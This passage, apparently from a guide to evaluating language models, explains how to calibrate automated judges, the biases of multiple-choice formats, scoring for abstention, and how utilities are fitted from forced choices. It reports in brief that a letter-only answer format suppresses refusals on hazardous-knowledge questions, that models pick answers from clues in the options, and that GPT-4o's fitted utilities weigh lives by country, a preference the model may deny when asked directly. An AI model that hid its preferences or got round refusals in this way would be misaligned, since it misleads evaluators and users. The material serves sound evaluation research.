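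To catch such faults, Chen uses eight checks. Five concern the state of the environment. For example, grading must not change that state, and grading the same run twice must give the same verdict. The other three are controls with known answers, including a do-nothing run and the reference solution. Chen then tested the checks by building 21 faulty graders that covered seven types of fault. Each was tried in two τ-bench domains and one artificial domain. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty grader behaved measurably differently from the correct one, and the checks caught 54 of these. The three misses all came from a grader that suppresses its own error messages, which made the check for errors look inapplicable. Since Chen wrote all the faults, the checks may do worse on faults that nobody has imagined.

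Chen also tested whether the language of the agents' documents affected how often they stalled. Chen defines stalling as at least five replies in a row of no more than two tokens each, with no use of tools. Translating the documents into Chinese made stalling rarer. Chen had predicted that the error messages would account for most of the effect, but they accounted for the least. Translating only the error messages lowered the stall rate from 9.8 to 4.5 per cent, while translating only the policy document lowered it to 2.6 per cent and only the tool descriptions to 0.7 per cent.

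The other negative result is that switching the simulated customer from English to Chinese had no consistent effect on how often one agent stalled. The agent stalled more often on retail tasks (13.2 per cent in Chinese against 6.5 in English) but less often on airline tasks (4.3 against 9.7). The retail result alone would have suggested that Chinese makes the agent less dependable. Chen also tried to apply the eight checks to a second benchmark but failed, because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final states.

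### Calibrating a judge against people

Controls can show that a judge is broken, but not how often it errs on ordinary answers. To find out, the evaluator draws a random sample of the answers, and people who can't see the judge's verdicts mark each one right or wrong. Suppose they mark 200:

| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: pass | 108 | 16 | 124 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 64 | 76 |
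| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge marks as right, here 108/120, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, here 64/80, or 0.80. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt to fix the mistakes in this sample needs a fresh sample to test the revised judge.

The judge and the people agree on 172 of the 200 answers, or 86 per cent, but they would agree on many of these by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

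κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The people mark 60 per cent of the answers right, the judge passes 62 per cent, and they agree on 86 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on 0.60 × 0.62 + 0.40 × 0.38, or 52.4 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524), or 0.71. If 95 per cent of answers are right, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95 per cent of the time but has a kappa of 0, because that is the agreement expected by chance.

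Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the judge from the table grades a set in which 95 per cent of the answers are right, agreement rises to about 90 per cent and kappa falls to 0.39, although the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Kappa on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to kappa on another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, prefers Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.70 for this judge on both sets.

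*Measurement Without Validity* cites a study by Gurram that compared several automatic graders with the same two people. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. The graders' agreement with them was 0.049 for a search for the target text, 0.567 for a single small language model and 0.432 for a panel of three language models, so adding judges doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

*Measurement Without Validity*, from August 2026, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 of them (47 per cent) report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The author chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this share isn't an estimate for the whole field. Five of the 55 also have no ratings of their own, so they have no agreement to report.

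The survey's four coders (its author and three language models) agreed more on which statistic a paper used than on whether that statistic was valid for the paper's design. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters and corrects for chance, was 0.834 for the first question and only 0.536 for the second. The survey's broader claim that about 80 per cent of the papers use an unsuitable or incomplete statistic, or none, depends on the second question, and the four coders' estimates of that share range from 60.7 to 84.4 per cent. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the quotations that the language models gave as evidence do not appear in the papers.

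### Correcting the score

Suppose the judge from the table now grades another 1,000 answers and passes 62 per cent. Some of these passes are right answers and some are mistakes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42/0.70, or 60 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models.

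The correction is small in this case because the false passes and false failures nearly cancel. If the true pass rate were 20 per cent, the same judge would report 34 per cent, and if it were 90 per cent, the judge would report 83 per cent. A 70-point gap between two models would therefore appear as 49 points. An imperfect judge always shrinks the measured gap between two models if its error rates are the same for both.

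The corrected score also needs a wider error bar, since the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues use

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate on *n* answers and *θ* is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ is estimated from *m*₀ wrong answers and the sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ right ones. In the example, the 95 per cent interval is ±8.0 points, whereas ignoring the judge's mistakes would give ±3.0. Even grading an unlimited number of answers would only narrow the interval to ±6.8, because there are only 200 human labels.

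### When the correction fails

The formula divides by Youden's J, so it becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, J is 0.10, and dividing by it multiplies every sampling error by ten. If J is zero, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula is undefined. The formula can also give impossible results. For the judge in the earlier paragraph, an observed rate of 15 per cent gives an estimated true rate of −7 per cent.

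A worse failure occurs if the evaluator calibrates the judge on one model's answers and applies the result to another's. Suppose model A is right 65 per cent of the time and model B 60 per cent. The judge has the sensitivity and specificity from the table on A's answers, but B's answers are so persuasive that its specificity drops to 0.60. The judge passes 65.5 per cent of A's answers and 70 per cent of B's. Correcting both scores with A's calibration gives 65 for A and 71 for B, which widens B's false lead from 4.5 points to about 6.

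Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5, and a comparison with shared calibration put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Evaluators therefore need some human labels for every model they compare, at least until they have shown that the judge treats those models alike.

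### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines a few human labels with many automatic verdicts. Instead of estimating two error rates, it estimates how far off the judge's average is:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled ones)

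In the original version λ is 1. In the example, people passed 60 per cent of the labelled answers and the judge passed 62. If the judge passed 65 per cent of the other 1,000, the estimate would be 60 + (65 − 62), or 63 per cent. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge that tracks people's verdicts poorly gets little weight. Here the best λ is about 0.6. The intervals for the example, with a true rate of 60 per cent, are:

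| Method | 95% interval, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone, uncorrected | ±3.0, but around 62 |
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.8 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±8.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±6.0 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.6 | ±5.2 |

The older correction does worse here than discarding the judge's grades. However, Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the labelled answers have a different mix of right and wrong from the answers under test, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can become biased under those conditions. It is therefore the better choice when the labelled answers are a random sample of the same model's answers, while the correction is worth considering when the labels come from elsewhere.

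According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method for AI evaluation assume that the evaluator's choice of which answers to label doesn't depend on earlier results. An evaluator who labels only the answers that look suspicious breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer versions.

### Comparing unit tests with human review

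Evaluators can check unit tests against human review too. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reported on an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the projects' tests in 38 per cent of runs, with an interval of ±19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and found that none of the 15 was ready to use.

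All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do the main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch. In *METR Research Update*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a METR author advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the study was so small.

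In a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. The models scored 35 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it.

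METR also looked for false failures. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where valid work had been rejected. That sample is too small to rule out faulty tests like those OpenAI found elsewhere in the benchmark.

How much of the gap counts as grader error depends on the claim being tested. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which is irrelevant if the claim is that the model can produce working code. They rejected others because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and those are false passes whatever the claim. The agents had only one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise after feedback, so METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models could do.

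### Errors in the human labels

The 68 per cent figure also shows that human graders can disagree, because the maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human-written changes as 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally harsh on good work by people and by AI. Nobody has tested this, and some maintainers may have recognised the old changes.

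People hardly agree on some questions. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated language models' replies about mental health. Their agreement was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. A grader calibrated to any one of the psychiatrists would look inaccurate to the others. The evaluator needs a clearer definition of a good reply before building a grader for such a test.

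Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and that the resulting labels are correct. If the labels are wrong, the correction carries their errors into the score. Suppose a judge is perfect, the true rate is 60 per cent, and people mislabel one answer in ten at random. Measured against their labels, the judge will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86, and the formula will change its accurate score of 60 per cent to 58 per cent, the rate that the people would report.

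If two people label each answer independently, the evaluator can measure their disagreement. Rechecking only the labels that conflict with the judge's verdict saves effort, but it makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The recheck can only bring labels closer to the judge's verdicts, and it misses any mistakes that the people and the judge share.

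## What does multiple choice do to the score when there is a right answer?

Many of the grader's mistakes disappear if the model only has to pick a letter. In a multiple-choice test, the model gets a question with several options, and the grader checks whether it picked the right one. This costs almost nothing, and nobody can dispute whether "C" matches "C". Frederick J. Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick, objective alternative to grading essays, according to Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. He later warned that tests of this kind reduce learning to finding shortcuts. (Forced choices between values or outcomes, where no option is correct, raise separate problems.)

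Multiple choice also changes the task, because the model only has to recognise the answer, not produce it. The model can gain marks by guessing, and the options may give the answer away. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested models on questions about the news with and without options. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher with options for Gemini 3 Pro, and about 21 points higher for GPT-4o mini, one of the weakest models in the comparison. Multiple choice therefore narrowed the gap between the two models.

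### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)/n, so k = (score − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 40 per cent on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 per cent. Out of 100 questions, the model can answer 20 and guesses on the other 80, getting a quarter of them, or another 20, right. Deducting 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, where n is the number of options, gives the same result, since 40 − 60/3 is also 20.

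*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training AI models, checked the formula by rebuilding its questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. The formula's curve fitted the scores of all four models well (R² of at least 0.94). But the fit also included the single-option case, which favours the formula because every model scores 100 per cent there. A good fit to average scores also doesn't show that each answer was either certain or a blind guess.

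Other kinds of behaviour produce the same 40 per cent:

| What the model does on 100 four-option questions | Questions it knows | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows 20 and guesses at random on 80 | 20 | 40% |
| Rules out two options on 60 and guesses between the other two, guesses blindly on 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Knows 40 and picks a tempting wrong option on 60 | 40 | 40% |

Language models often behave as in the last two rows. Partial knowledge may make their guesses better than chance, or a common misconception may make them worse. At temperature zero, a model usually picks the same option every time instead of guessing at random, so repeated runs can't separate guesses from knowledge. It is safer to treat the corrected score as a rescaling that puts chance at zero than as the share of questions the model can answer without guessing.

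### Two ways to read an answer

An evaluator can take the model's choice to be whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" it assigns the highest probability as the next token. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this suited older models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. A chat model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, so the most probable letter may not match its written response. The evaluator can instead let the model write its answer and then extract the choice from the text.

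Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two methods on six chat models. Three of their results on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects, were:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from letter probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

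Accuracies can be similar even when many individual answers disagree, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in the moral scenarios subject, which was visible only in the text. These models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in the ones that followed instructions better.

Extracting the chosen option from a model's answer can also introduce errors. On answers to opinion-survey questions, Wang and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55 per cent of cases, while a small language model trained for the task did so in 99 per cent. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate model for extraction, with instructions not to solve the question. That model returns an option, "no answer" or "multiple answers", and the evaluator must decide how to score the last two.

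The evaluator can't always choose how to read a model's choice, since many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, reads open models' choices from probabilities and closed models' choices from the text they write. For open models, it uses the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length because longer texts are less probable. The difference in method may therefore account for part of any score gap between an open and a closed model on this benchmark.

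### Preferences for letters and positions

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that many favoured certain answer letters. LLaMA 30B scored 53.1 per cent on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2 when every right answer was at A, and 41.2 when every right answer was at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo led it by 14 points in the original order but fell behind it, with 65.3, when every right answer was at A.

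A model may favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that "B" might label the first option, and removed them in another. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters that held the right answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so the letters caused most of the bias. Some other models still favored certain positions.

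Recent models are less sensitive, but not uniformly so. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, also moved the right answer through all four positions. The gaps between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points and with extended reasoning switched off, include:

| Model | English, direct answer | English, told to think step by step | Chinese, told to think step by step |
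| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The smallest model was more biased than the others, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. But DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, did no better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on direct answers. Step-by-step reasoning helped more consistently in English. Li and colleagues also describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune, although the multiple-choice evidence comes only from DeepSeek's models. GPT-5.2's result in Chinese shows that a check in English may not carry over to other languages.

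A model can be almost equally accurate wherever the right answer is placed and still change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions so that each option appeared once at every position. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy varied little with the position of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, but it changed its choice at least once on 22.5 per cent of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 5.56 points and changed its choice on 54.7 per cent. Telling Llama to reason first reduced the standard deviation to 0.81 points, but the model still changed its choice on 53.3 per cent.

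Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how the two kinds of instability are related. If a model sticks to the same option through a full set of rotations, it picks each letter exactly once. Only questions on which it changes its choice can make the letter totals uneven, and so

unevenness of all choices = flip rate × unevenness of choices on flipping questions

where the flip rate is the share of questions on which the choice changes, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that flips on 40 per cent of questions with an unevenness of 5 points has the same overall unevenness, 2 points, as one that flips on 10 per cent with an unevenness of 20. The first has many unstable answers and the second has a strong preference for certain letters.

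Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This is consistent with a model narrowing the choice to two, a possibility the correction for guessing ignores. On other questions, models gave the same wrong answer in every order, so a stable answer doesn't prove that the model knows the right one.

### What shuffling can fix

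Shuffling the options of each question stops the right answers from falling mostly under one letter, which is particularly useful when a language model wrote the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to put the right answer at A when they wrote mathematics questions. If the options were not shuffled, a model that also tends to choose A would get some of these questions right without solving them.

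A single shuffle turns the effect of order into random error but doesn't make the model's choices stable. The evaluator can reduce this error by asking each question in every rotation and averaging the scores, which takes four times as many queries when there are four options. Ok and colleagues compared two remedies that need fewer queries. One estimates the model's preference for each letter from 5 per cent of the questions and divides it out of the rest. The other asks each question in one order and its reverse, then picks the option with the highest product of its two probabilities. Both roughly halved the gap in accuracy between positions, but only the second noticeably reduced flips, by about a third. Some of that reduction came from choosing the same wrong option more consistently.

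Questions with options such as "all of the above" or "both A and B" need separate treatment, because shuffling the options can make them nonsensical. Hanna and Feng found 41 MMLU questions whose right answer was such an option, and it was option D in 37 of them. A model that does unusually well or badly when the answer is D may therefore be reacting to the type of question rather than to the answer's position.

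### Answering from the options alone

Shuffling the options can't help if the right one looks different from the others. One chemistry question in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor to MMLU, asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly. The right answer, "0", is the only option without the unit J/K, so anyone can pick it as the odd one out. Gemma 3 27B got the question wrong because it calculated the change for the gas but left out the surroundings, then chose the option nearest its result.

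Chandak and colleagues measured how much such clues reveal by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They tested it on questions that they had kept out of its training:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
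| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |

Adding more options doesn't necessarily solve the problem. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the chance score from 25 to 10 per cent but left the trained model's accuracy about the same. The new options were apparently easy to tell from the right answers.

These results show that the clues exist, but they don't show whether a model uses them when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models can also beat chance from the options alone, though longer reasoning barely improved their scores. A model that can't see the question may still reach the right answer legitimately, for example by inferring the question from the options and answering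 it.

An evaluator can run a control to check whether a model is using the options rather than the question to choose its answers. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a control that pairs each question with another question's options. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance, and one that stays above chance must be using the options.

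Reading tests need a similar control, in which the model answers without seeing the passage. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that on questions from RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3 per cent with the passage and 67.4 per cent without it. The model could therefore reach most of its score with only the question and options.

### Free answers matched to a reference

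Chandak and colleagues propose a method they call answer matching, which removes the options. The model answers the question in its own words, and a second language model decides whether the answer matches the correct option from the original test. This is easier than judging without a reference answer, because the second model doesn't have to solve the question.

They first tested it on hard problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which software can reliably check free-form answers. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the software's. Like Cohen's kappa, Scott's π corrects for chance agreement, but it assumes that both graders have the same underlying pass rate.

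| Method | Scott's π |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

In about 85 per cent of the multiple-choice disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. π is low mainly because picking an answer is a different task from producing one, and the comparison uses producing as its standard. The low π doesn't mean that the multiple-choice grader misread any letters.

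For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two of the researchers graded free answers from four models by hand. The best matchers agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers graded mostly as the matchers did, by comparing each answer with the reference. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that matchers can compare two answers, but it doesn't show that the references are right.

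Answer matching also changed some models' ranks. On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested got about 60 per cent. Evaluating 17 models cost no more in total than with multiple choice, and less with some matchers. Models wrote more when they saw options, often because they solved the problem first and then reconsidered when their answer wasn't on the list. That extra text cost more than running the matcher.

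The main drawback is that many questions have to be dropped, because without their options they make no sense ("Which of the following is true?") or have several right answers. Filtering these out left 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and 493 of 800 sampled from MMLU-Pro, even though an earlier filter had already removed over half of MMLU-Pro. Law, psychology and history lost the most, so the remaining questions represent a narrower construct. The team didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or a list of possibilities. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

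### Refusals that multiple choice hides

The answer format can also determine whether a model refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

For the open-ended version, they removed the options and reworded 830 questions that depended on them. Llama answered each question ten times and Qwen eight times, and software counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice version, they told the models to output only a letter, and took the most probable next token as the response. Any token other than A, B, C or D counted as a refusal.

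Llama refused in about 10 per cent of its open-ended runs and Qwen in about 1 per cent. When the same questions were multiple choice, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open-ended runs. Llama was about as accurate on those questions as on the ones it had never refused, and Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation between refusals and right answers.

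The instruction to give only a letter had more effect on refusals than the options themselves. The team took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, kept the options, and varied the instructions. Adding the letter-only instruction lowered the probability that the response would begin like a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. When the model was told only that the question was multiple choice, the probability stayed between 0.34 and 0.52.

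A high WMDP score is evidence that a model can recognise hazardous facts, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would disclose them to a stranger. Multiple choice suits tests of capability, but tests of propensity also need open questions.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The two formats used different definitions of refusal, and a search for set phrases can miss a refusal in which the model politely changes the subject. Both models are also small. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gringras in which switching formats shifted scores on other safety benchmarks by 5 to 20 points.

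### Letting the model answer "I do not know"

If a test includes an "I do not know" option but gives one mark for a right answer and zero for everything else, a model gets the highest expected score by guessing whenever it is unsure. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) analyses a rule that gives zero for abstaining and applies the guessing correction to wrong answers, deducting 1/(N − 1) for each, where *N* is the number of options. Under this rule a blind guess gains nothing on average, but a model that can rule out even one wrong option still does better by guessing than by abstaining.

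A larger penalty can demand more confidence. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and loses *c* marks for a wrong answer, its expected score is p − (1 − p)c. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the evaluator sets

c = t/(1 − t)

which is 1/3 for a threshold of 25 per cent and 3 for a threshold of 75. The penalty can change the ranking, as in this invented example with 100 four-option questions:

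| | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" | Marks, no penalty | Marks, penalty 1/3 | Marks, penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 60 | −20 |
| Model B | 65 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 63.3 | 50 |

Model A may be better for brainstorming, where a person checks each suggestion, and model B for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. The evaluator should put the scoring rule in the prompt, because otherwise the model can't adjust its answers to the penalty.

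Models don't always choose "none of the above" when they should. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* deleted the right answer from questions and told 11 models that they could answer "none". They still picked a wrong option in 12 to 97.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. "None of the above" differs from "I do not know" because it is a claim about the other options and can itself be right or wrong.

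*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) also removes the right answer, but offers four marks for a correct answer and deducts half a mark, one mark or two for a wrong one. If the options did include a right answer, a model should abstain only when its confidence in its best option was below 11, 20 or 33 per cent respectively. An answer may therefore be a reasonable guess by a model that hasn't detected that the right option is missing.

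An abstention doesn't always mean that the model doesn't know the answer, either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions, and the accuracy of three models fell by an average of 19.8 points. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5 per cent of the time, often on questions they had previously answered correctly. Adding the option to multiple-choice questions made little difference. An evaluator can check for this effect by running the questions with and without the option. Evaluators can also publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that readers can apply a penalty that suits their own use.

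## Can forced choices show what a model prefers?

Some forced choices have no right answer. An evaluator may ask a model whether it would prefer a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, or whether it agrees that taxes on the rich are too high. Evaluators use such questions to measure propensities, and some also use them to study what would be good for AI systems, in case those systems have interests. Here, "preference" means a regular pattern in a model's choices, whether or not the model has feelings.

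### From choices to a utility scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they presented every pair in both orders.

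They then converted the choices into utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes the model tends to choose. A model doesn't always make the same choice between two outcomes, so they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a fresh draw from a bell curve on each occasion, with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The outcome with the higher draw wins, so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

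P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 0.6 and a horse has a mean of 0, both with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or 73 per cent.

In practice, the evaluator observes the 73 per cent and looks for utilities that would produce it. A single pair can't test the method, because every percentage corresponds to some difference in utility, but adding a third outcome makes a test possible. If the model chooses the horse over a cloud storage account 69 per cent of the time, and the account's variance is also 0.5, the horse's mean is 0.5 higher than the account's. The kayak's mean is then 1.1 higher than the account's, so the model should choose the kayak over the account 86 per cent of the time. If it did so only 40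 per cent of the time, no set of utilities could reproduce all three results.

A utility of 0.6 for kayaks means only that the model tends to choose them over outcomes with lower utilities. It doesn't mean that the model likes kayaks, because the scale has no natural zero.

### What coherent choices establish

Mazeika and colleagues found that, among 23 models, the larger ones made more coherent choices. Their preferences ran in a circle less often, with *x* chosen over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The utilities fitted to larger models' choices were also better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

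The pattern held under many superficial changes. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, with labels other than A and B, and when the question followed long extracts from software projects. The pattern also partly held in free-text answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

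Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and subject.

When a model's choices are coherent, one ranking summarises many of them and predicts others made in the same format. The ranking can reveal patterns that a direct question would miss. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries to calculate that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

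Coherent choices don't show where a model's ranking of outcomes comes from. A program that always picked the longer description would never pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Translating or rewording the descriptions would probably expose that program, but not one that picked whichever outcome newspapers describe more favourably. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do more than repeat their training data, though they found that larger models' utilities resemble each other and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

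A coherent ranking does not show that a model will act on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the utilities and what the models did.

### Does the format create the preference?

The template Mazeika and colleagues used has no option for "neither" or "it depends". A person forced to choose might think the question absurd and pick a letter anyway, and that letter would be poor evidence of what they would do in a real situation. The same may be true of a model's answer.

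Mazeika and colleagues reply that models can express indifference even in this format. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. So it stuck to "A" only when the two options were close in value. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, which made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices for a wide range of models.

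This explains close calls well, but a 50–50 split can also come from a model that ignores the question. Averaging can't help if a model would normally decline to take sides but always picks the same side when forced, because its result then looks like a strong preference.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had already developed a way to tell some of these cases apart. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios with two possible actions each. In about half of them one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. A model can express that choice as "A" or as "I slow down", so the team used rules to map each answer to an action. They asked every question in six forms (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders) and averaged the results:

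P(action) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₆)/6

where P₁ is the probability that the model chooses the action when asked in the first form, and so on. They also calculated a consistency score, which is 1 if all six forms give the same probabilities and falls as they diverge. A model that always picks the first action listed and a model that picks at random both average 50 per cent. The first has a consistency of 0 and the second a consistency of 1.

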